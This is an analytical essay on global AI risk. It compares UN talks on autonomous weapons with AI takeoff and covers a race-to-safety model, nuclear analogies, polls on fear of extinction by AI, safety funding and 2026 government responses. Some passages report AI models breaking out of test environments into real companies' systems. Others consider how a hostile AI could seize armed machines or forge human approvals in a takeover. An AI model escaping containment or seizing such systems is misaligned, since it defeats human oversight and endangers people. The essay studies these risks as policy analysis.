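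| General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2024 figures come from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, and the 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The 2024 resolution also provided for informal talks in New York (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). In 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

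The resolutions' few opponents matter more than their number suggests because they include three large arms producers. The United States, Russia and Israel all voted against the 2025 resolution, though the United States had not opposed the 2024 one. China abstained both times.

### What the 2026 talks produced

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the expert group agreed on a report. It describes autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, requires "control and human judgment", and covers ways to reduce risk and assign responsibility. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who led the group, called the result monumental. Austria's delegate complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute. The statements appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference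 of the High Contracting Parties*.

A definition of autonomous weapons was hard to agree on. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon could meet this description even if a person had set the parameters of its targets. At the last session, the chair explained that the test was what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, he also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers had identified and a whole category of targets. A weapon that selects on its own which members of a category to attack still counts as autonomous.

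Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomy could reduce the harm war does. The last claim could be true, since a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, but outsiders have no good way to check how accurately a military's weapons identify people. Supporters of new rules reply that the laws of war place duties on people and states, not machines. It may therefore be unclear who is responsible when a weapon picks the wrong target, according to in den Bosch, speaking to ThePrint.

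The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations, and midway through the week 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

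*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed overnight. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his view of the motives is partisan, but other reports confirm the outcome. States will spend two more years elaborating an instrument, and they have not decided whether it will be binding. ABC News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

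### Why weapons got a forum first

The campaign got a forum quickly because a suitable treaty already existed. The CCW allows members to add protocols on particular weapons, and in 1995 they added one banning blinding lasers before armies had adopted them. Some of the campaign's organisations also had experience from helping to win bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Campaigners could describe autonomous weapons in terms diplomats already used, such as a commander's ability to tell soldiers from civilians.

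Researchers asking for limits on takeoff had none of these advantages. Takeoff has had no victims, and it isn't a weapon, so a convention on weapons doesn't cover it. Defence ministries buy drones and can agree to stop, but private companies build the most advanced AI, mostly for civilian customers. The researchers also had to persuade governments that takeoff was possible, whereas by 2014 people had already seen remotely piloted drones and could imagine autonomous ones.

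Despite the early start and twelve years of meetings, states still haven't agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, even though these weapons are much easier to explain than AI takeoff.

### How military AI could make takeoff more dangerous

The most general link between the two dangers is an arms race. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the General Assembly's concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race". If governments came to see the most capable AI as decisive in war, they might press developers to skip tests that would reveal dangerous goals.

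*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for ability minus safety wins. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster.

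Suppose there are two teams and each knows how able the other is. The leader is ahead by *d*. Its rival can win only by choosing a safety level more than *d* below the leader's, which gives it slightly less than an *s* − *d* chance of winning safely. If it lets the leader win, the result is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Cutting corners is therefore tempting whenever *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being greater than *d* ÷ *e*. The leader can be no safer than that without losing the race:

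s = d ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Safety the leader chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, a race between hostile militaries is far more dangerous than one between companies that could accept coming second. The percentages mean little, since the model assumes that making AI safer always slows development, while customers may prefer to buy AI that behaves reliably. A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect the commercial race, and it would reduce the danger only if it made governments less afraid of losing.

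Nuclear command links AI to nuclear weapons more directly. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. An automated system following the satellite data might have passed on the warning. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that, according to experts and former officers, AI could bring new kinds of error, because false or corrupted data might "poison" the systems that advise leaders and lead to a hasty launch. The same concern appears in the Global Challenges Foundation's latest AI chapter.

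In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

That vote is weak evidence that they want machines to launch missiles. Britain, France and the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When American diplomats explained another 2025 vote, on military AI in general, they objected to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over an important technology, according to Klare. That objection may also explain the nuclear vote. Still, a promise about the final decision doesn't cover software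 that detects missiles or recommends a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide may have little else to rely on.

An AI already out of control might also use military systems against people. RAND's study of extinction concluded that a hostile AI would need control over key physical systems, and autonomous weapons would be useful systems to seize. Human soldiers can refuse an order, desert or warn others. An army of machines would remove that obstacle for a superintelligence or a general planning a coup.

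A rule requiring human approval for each attack might not help if the AI had hacked the network that carries the approvals, because it could forge them. A drone that makes its own decisions without a radio link might be harder to hijack in flight, although its software could be compromised before takeoff. The number of armed machines and the security of their software may therefore matter as much as their autonomy.

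### The case for keeping the problems apart

Critics of the link between autonomous weapons and AI takeoff argue that the two problems need different remedies. A company could still automate its AI research under a complete ban on autonomous weapons, and people could still put face recognition on drones if superintelligence were completely banned.

Linking the two issues can also harm both campaigns. A diplomat who considers superintelligence far-fetched may dismiss a practical proposal about drones if it comes with warnings of extinction. Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups have framed autonomous weapons as "an existential debate", in ABC News' words. That framing suits a dispute over whether machines should decide who dies, but it could lead listeners to think that the drones themselves might wipe out humanity. Conversely, people who have seen drones shot down and jammed may conclude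 that a superintelligence would be just as easy to stop.

The critics are right about the remedies, and for most purposes a list of global risks should treat autonomous weapons and AI takeoff separately. But their shared causes matter. Rivalry between governments could speed up both, and keeping AI from corrupting nuclear decisions would be worthwhile whether the error came from a crude program or a superintelligence. Both points hold even if drones never develop into superintelligent machines.

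### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons have been an obvious model for controlling advanced AI since 2023, when the Center for AI Safety listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war in its one-sentence statement. Both technologies could kill enormous numbers of people, and some of the scientists closest to the work on each asked for international control. The comparison is less reassuring given how nuclear control works in practice.

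After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the public knew that atomic bombs worked and could see photographs of what one had done to a city. AI takeoff might offer no such demonstration, because the public can't see research speeding up inside a company, and a successful takeover would leave people unable to respond. A failed takeover might serve as a warning, but even Hiroshima did not lead to early control. In 1946 the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968.

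Nuclear control also depends on scarce materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a bomb, and it is physically impossible to make one with a few grams. The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, which only a few factories can make. But better software can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If that number halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller data centres, or governments would have to restrict research into more efficient software.

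Warheads can also be counted. Until it expired in February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. An AI model is a file, and one with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft as it could with a warhead. Running many copies still requires chips, so inspectors would do better to count chips than models.

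Deterrence is harder to apply to a hostile superintelligence than to a nuclear-armed state. The leaders of nuclear-armed states hold back partly because they want to survive and know that the other side could retaliate. A superintelligence would have no population to protect and might have copies in several countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, instead applies deterrence to the states building AI. It argues that a state trying to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and might therefore hold back.

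Deterrence could work if states recognised a dangerous project in time. Satellites can usually detect a missile launch, although false alarms happen, as in 1983. They can't detect a software breakthrough, so rivals might miss one or imagine one that had not happened. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

Another difference is that companies can profit from selling AI to the public. Governments built the first atomic bombs, and no company could sell one to the public. Nuclear power has a civilian market, but most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Companies can use the same AI chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a more dangerous model the next, and they would lose revenue if governments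 limited either activity.

### Treaties and inspection

A nuclear-style treaty is easier to imagine for superintelligence than for autonomous weapons, at least while training the largest models takes data centres too big to hide. Scher and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI chips, limiting the scale of training and restricting some research. Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect because an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that waits for human approval, and its owner could change the setting after the inspectors left.

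Checking software would require access that states may refuse. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record, before the expert group adopted its report, that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. AI companies would object similarly, because a rival could profit from what inspectors saw. Inspectors might avoid part of this problem by monitoring how many chips run together and for how long, but they would learn little about whether the work was dangerous.

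Unlimited inspection could also make a race more dangerous. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger rises when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. A treaty would therefore need to restrict what developers do as well as reveal their progress.

The CCW's definition is a more encouraging precedent for a treaty against takeoff, which would have to restrict a capability whatever its purpose. The convention's 128 members have agreed to describe a class of AI systems by what the systems can do. They could agree partly because the description imposes no new duties by itself. They might have fought much harder over the same words in a binding ban.

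Campaigners now want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, so that Russia and the United States cannot veto it. Supporters of the landmine ban did the same in the 1990s. Their treaty helped even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out, because every country that gave up its mines left fewer in the ground. But a single developer outside a treaty could be enough to cause an AI takeoff, so a treaty without the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are, would do little to prevent one.

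Countries can also leave treaties, and several have moved to leave the landmine treaty as security in Europe has worsened. A country that left a nuclear treaty without any enriched uranium would usually need years to build a bomb, which would give others time to respond. They might have less time if a country left an AI treaty with its data centres intact and its old models in storage, because it might only need to restart the models.

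## Public and official attention, and the label "fringe"

A treaty on AI takeoff would need governments, and probably voters, to take the danger seriously. For years, people who worried about takeoff heard that it was a fringe concern. The label can mean that few people believe in the danger, that few consider it important, that few researchers or funders work on it, or that governments ignore it. Each claim can be checked separately against polls, budgets and official statements. As of December 2026, the best available evidence still suggests that few people rank AI among the most important issues, and it is partly true that few researchers and funders work on the danger. It is no longer true that few people believe in it or that governments ignore it.

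### How many people fear extinction by AI

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. An earlier question in the survey had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have raised that figure. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 Americans without that wording. This poll included an option to say that extinction by AI was impossible and listed eight other possible causes of extinction. Again, 46 percent were concerned about AI.

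AI ranked fifth among the nine causes. About two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and about as many were concerned about a world war doing so. The share was 53 percent for pandemics and 52 percent for climate change. An act of God (42 percent) and an asteroid impact (37 percent) ranked just below AI.

One result from the second poll is a reason for caution about all these figures. YouGov asked about human extinction in general before mentioning any cause, and only 43 percent were concerned. That is hard to reconcile with the 66 percent who were concerned about nuclear weapons alone, since anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity has reason to worry about extinction in general. Naming a cause probably raises concern by giving people something to picture.

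The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) got much lower figures in the same month when it asked 2,444 Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a fixed period. Nine percent thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. When participants had to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, 4 percent chose AI, 8 percent a pandemic and 42 percent nuclear war.

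In an August 2025 poll, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes. Nuclear war was chosen by 55 percent, climate change by 34 percent, a pandemic by 26 percent and an asteroid by 22 percent. AI, at 16 percent, and a volcano or tsunami, at 15 percent, were effectively tied because the margin of error was almost four points.

The limit of three choices also meant that choosing one hazard left fewer choices for the others. AI was chosen by 12 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans, but 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. Democrats may therefore have been just as worried about AI but had fewer choices left.

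Concern has not risen steadily as YouGov has repeated its original question. The share of people concerned was 46 percent in April 2023 and 36 percent in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reports. It was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June, according to YouGov (2025). Early in 2026, YouGov found 41 percent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though that question didn't single out AI.

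In 2016, only 5 percent of Britons chose robots or AI when asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction, a share most people would consider fringe. YouGov (2023) reported a ten-point rise after the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement.

In the second 2023 poll, 63 percent of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. This doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 and over, and they probably also used AI more.

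### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence pursue the right goals. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Paul Christiano, who has long argued that takeoff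 will be gradual, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. This was two months before METR published its study of Anthropic.

Coxon was warning specifically about takeoff. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts that he told CNN current models didn't scare him as much as the idea of AI being used to "make itself more intelligent". In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Models from several developers had also recently broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems.

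By 10 September, Hubinger's warning had about 40 million views and one of Coxon's had 24 million. View counts measure how often a post appeared on a screen, not how many people read or believed it.

The estimates weren't new. Nolan points out that the typical AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2022 survey had already put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of AI at 10 percent. The September warnings are therefore better evidence of how openly insiders now discuss the danger than of a change in the odds.

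Several polls followed within weeks. The research company Public First questioned 2,064 Americans for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent of them thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The American magazine The Argument polled voters in May and June, before the warnings, for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and 27 percent thought human extinction by AI was likely.

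The table shows how much the answer depends on the question.

| Poll of Americans | Belief or concern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
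| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction by AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

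Three of the four rows from April 2023 come from one survey, and even these range from 4 to 22 percent. The figures of 46 percent in 2023 and 73 percent in 2026 therefore don't show that fear rose by that amount. Someone can be concerned about a possible threat without expecting extinction. In December 2025, nine months before the warnings, YouGov found 75 percent of Britons concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, so wording of this kind could produce a very high figure without Coxon's influence.

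YouGov's original question gives the fairest comparison over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern among American liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. AI has become a more partisan subject, and President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in another September poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Still, 60 percent of Trump voters in the Public First poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

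It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed. YouGov's comparison covers more than three years, and the Public First poll had no earlier version for comparison. On a different question, Quinnipiac found in September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

None of these polls asked about takeoff by name. Quinnipiac came closest to separating loss of control from misuse. In its poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so, which is far too large a share to call a fringe. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

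### Belief without priority

The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters. Although 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. In all, 25 percent thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two.

That leaves about 2 percent who expected extinction and also ranked AI highly, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, about one in seventeen ranked AI highly, and the small difference may be due to rounding. Expecting AI to end humanity made almost no difference to whether someone treated it as a leading political issue.

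The magazine's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. Some may rank the cost of living first because it affects them this month and a politician could do something about it. The question as reported had no deadline, so others may think extinction is likely but centuries away. A few may think nobody can prevent it. Still, these results give a politician little reason to expect that a position on superintelligence will win or lose many votes.

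Other surveys suggest that extinction isn't on people's minds much. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent of Americans worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry, and this expectation predicted worry better than an expectation of extinction did. Later that year, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 18 percent of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

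How much voters care about an issue can change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls gave little sign of how strongly voters would react to the end of the constitutional right to abortion until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis for AI to matter to voters in the same way. If that crisis were a takeoff, voters' concern might come too late.

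The Argument's survey is also three months older than the September warnings, so 6 percent may now be too low. The later polls show plenty of support for action, but not how much people would give up for it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but people who support a rule in a poll may not base their vote on it.

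### Researchers and money

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Florian Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a large database of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. About 150 new ones appear each year. The researchers grouped documents that cite many of the same works into ten clusters, whose subjects included advanced AI, climate change and pandemics.

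AI is therefore a central topic in this field, but the field is tiny, and a small number of authors write much of it. The count also misses a lot of relevant work that doesn't use the words "existential risk", including some research on how to stop models from deceiving their users and the work of most volcanologists.

Counting people avoids some of this problem. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the AI safety field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on related work such as policy, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. These figures depend on which organisations and jobs are counted. Even so, more employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter than the roughly 1,100 people McAleese estimated were working full-time on AI safety the year before.

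Money is harder to compare, because some of it comes from charities, some from governments and some from companies that don't publish what they spend on safety. The following figures are approximate and date from the mid-2020s:

- Charitable grants for AI safety came to a little over $100 million a year.
- Charitable grants for reducing nuclear risk were about $30 million to $50 million a year, after the MacArthur Foundation, long the largest funder, left the field.
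- The American government spent about $2.5 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and materials.
- The American agency that develops medicines and vaccines for pandemics and biological attacks received about $1 billion a year.
- The U.S. Geological Survey's volcano programme received less than $40 million a year, mostly for monitoring ordinary volcanoes.

By these figures, AI safety gets more charitable money than nuclear risk and probably more money of any kind than supervolcanoes. It gets far less government money than nuclear weapons or disease, though governments have started to spend on it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has had a budget of about £66 million a year.

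Funding for AI safety compares much less favourably with spending by the AI industry. The largest technology companies spent more than $300 billion in 2025 on data centres and other long-term investments, over two thousand times the charitable grants for AI safety. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the companies' own safety teams and includes much equipment that has nothing to do with takeoff. But even if total spending on safety were ten times the charitable figure, the companies would have invested more than two hundred times as much.

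Few researchers and funders work on the danger of AI takeoff compared with the number in the AI industry, but more work on it than on supervolcanoes. Whether that is too few depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

### Why a widespread fear gets little attention

People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. This may lead them to underestimate the risk of human extinction, since nobody can remember one. Yudkowsky applied the heuristic to global catastrophes in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), his other chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's book. One of his examples was flood insurance, which many people on flood plains don't buy even at a subsidised price, apparently because they can't imagine a flood much worse than those they remember.

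The American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener made a similar argument in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). He argued that the public often worries more than experts do about familiar risks, and often worries less than they do about very rare catastrophes. Frightening events lead people to demand new laws, but a catastrophe that has never happened produces no such demand.

The polls only partly fit this explanation. Almost every adult remembers a pandemic, yet Americans choose nuclear war as a cause of extinction about twice as often as a pandemic. In 2025, they also chose asteroids more often than AI, although nobody alive has seen a large impact. People remember surviving COVID-19, which may make a pandemic easy to imagine but extinction from one hard to believe. Memory may affect how urgent a danger feels more than whether people think it could kill everyone.

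Wiener gave two further reasons for neglect. The first is numbing. People often feel more for one identified victim than for a million anonymous ones, so a larger disaster doesn't bring proportionally more concern. The second is that the law can't punish anyone after a disaster that destroys the courts, which would remain a problem even if everyone judged the risk correctly. This second reason applies especially well to AI companies. Even if the courts survived, Anthropic, whose valuation could approach $2 trillion according to Nolan, couldn't pay more than it was worth, however much damage it did.

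Another common explanation is that takeoff sounds like science fiction, but that alone is not enough to make people dismiss a danger. Yudkowsky has warned that people reason from films as if they were evidence. A viewer who has seen a film about robots may expect a war against metal soldiers and dismiss the whole subject as silly. Yet when the August 2025 poll asked about possible causes of extinction, 16 percent of Americans chose AI, while only 2 percent chose an alien invasion and 3 percent a zombie apocalypse.

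Fiction could make people more afraid of AI. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9 percent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, 48 percent did in a poll by Rethink Priorities, which described AI differently and suggested that Monmouth's wording might bring a hostile machine to mind. The polls also offered different answer options, so the comparison is only weak evidence that fiction increases fear, but it gives no sign that robot stories reassure people.

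Some researchers blame neglect of extinction risks on most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction not having been born, so they can't vote or give money. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how much people think about these future people in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a series of experiments with 2,507 British and American participants. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

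Only about a quarter chose the step from 80 to 100 percent. The first step, from 0 to 80 percent, kills four times as many people, so choosing it makes sense for someone counting deaths. Someone counting future generations would choose the second, because only that step prevents them from existing. When Schubert and colleagues told participants that survivors would go on to build a far better world, about three-quarters chose the second step. People seem to value the future when someone draws their attention to it, but they don't usually think of it unprompted.

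This is good evidence about why people don't give extinction special priority over other disasters, but it explains less about why AI gets low priority. Hubinger's estimate concerns the next ten years, so most of the victims would be people who are alive now. Someone who believed it would have reason to want the problem solved for their own survival, even if they didn't care about future generations.

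The last explanation is that the people giving the warnings sell the product. A company that calls its technology powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September. In the Public First poll, 26 percent of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were meant as marketing, and about half thought the leaders sincerely believed them. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, answered the accusation by saying he would give up his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival.

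Marketing is a poor explanation for the warnings from Coxon, who resigned, and from the employees who told potential investors that their company had no plan for a central safety problem. It is a more plausible explanation for executives' warnings. But suspicion of AI companies doesn't seem to stop people from fearing their products. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 percent must hold both views. Distrust could still reduce the effect of a particular warning, and it might be a reason to want regulation.

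### How asteroid defence became respectable

Asteroid defence is a useful precedent because it also once struggled to be taken seriously. In the 1980s and early 1990s, astronomers who proposed searching for dangerous asteroids complained of a "giggle factor" because officials and journalists found the subject funny. Like AI takeoff, asteroid impacts were associated with films and had no modern victims.

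The evidence then became easier to see. During the 1980s and 1990s, geologists built a strong case that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks larger than Earth. Four years later, NASA set a goal of finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. In 2013, a much smaller object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mainly with broken glass.

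Funding followed slowly. NASA spent about $4 million on the search for near-Earth asteroids in 2009 and about $40 million in 2014, and its planetary defence budget later exceeded $200 million a year. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft, which cost about $325 million, deliberately hit a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened the asteroid's orbital period by about half an hour. Few people now consider planetary defence fringe, although the chance of a large impact this century is far lower than almost any published estimate of the risk from AI.

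This history shows that people can come to take a danger seriously without a catastrophe. The cases of AI models breaking into companies may have had a similar effect to the comet in 1994, since they showed people a small version of something they had only heard described. But asteroid defence was easier to support, because astronomers could count the asteroids they had found and report steady progress. The search also did not reduce any company's profits or put any country behind its rivals, as limits on AI research might. Even if people take the danger from AI seriously, they may not act on it as readily.

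### What governments did in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon reach a point where it improves itself without human direction, which is a description of takeoff. When Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, Burnham plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting.

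The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay with a similar warning the same month. The essay argued that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered it the strongest language about existential risk in a Chinese outlet of such authority. The journal exists to explain the party's thinking, so its editors probably published the warning deliberately, though an essay isn't policy.

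In the United States, attention has come mainly from Congress. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that after the September warnings, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said "we need to pump the brakes" until the country had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which has become law. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

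The proposals differ in how well they would deal with a takeoff. The MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a company released an advanced model. That could prevent a dangerous product from reaching the public, but a takeoff could begin with a model that a company used only for its own research. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, addresses this more directly by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how quickly AI's abilities grow.

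These statements and bills show that governments no longer ignore the danger, but not that they will restrict anything. The late Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers so often fail to act together against threats to humanity as a whole. In his account, much depends on how leaders describe the threat. Rivals have a reason to cooperate if leaders present a technology as a danger to everyone, but a reason to race if leaders present it as a danger to their own nation should a rival get it first. The second description prevailed in the failed 1946 talks on atomic energy.

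Burnham and the *Qiushi* essay present loss of control of AI as a danger to humanity, while President Trump treats AI development as an economic and technological priority. In Washington, politicians of both parties are debating how to add safeguards without falling behind China. On Sears's account, whether leaders describe AI as a danger or a priority matters more than how often they mention extinction.

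Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. That would be quick for a new regulator, but too late if AI systems took over within a year, as Christiano thinks they could.
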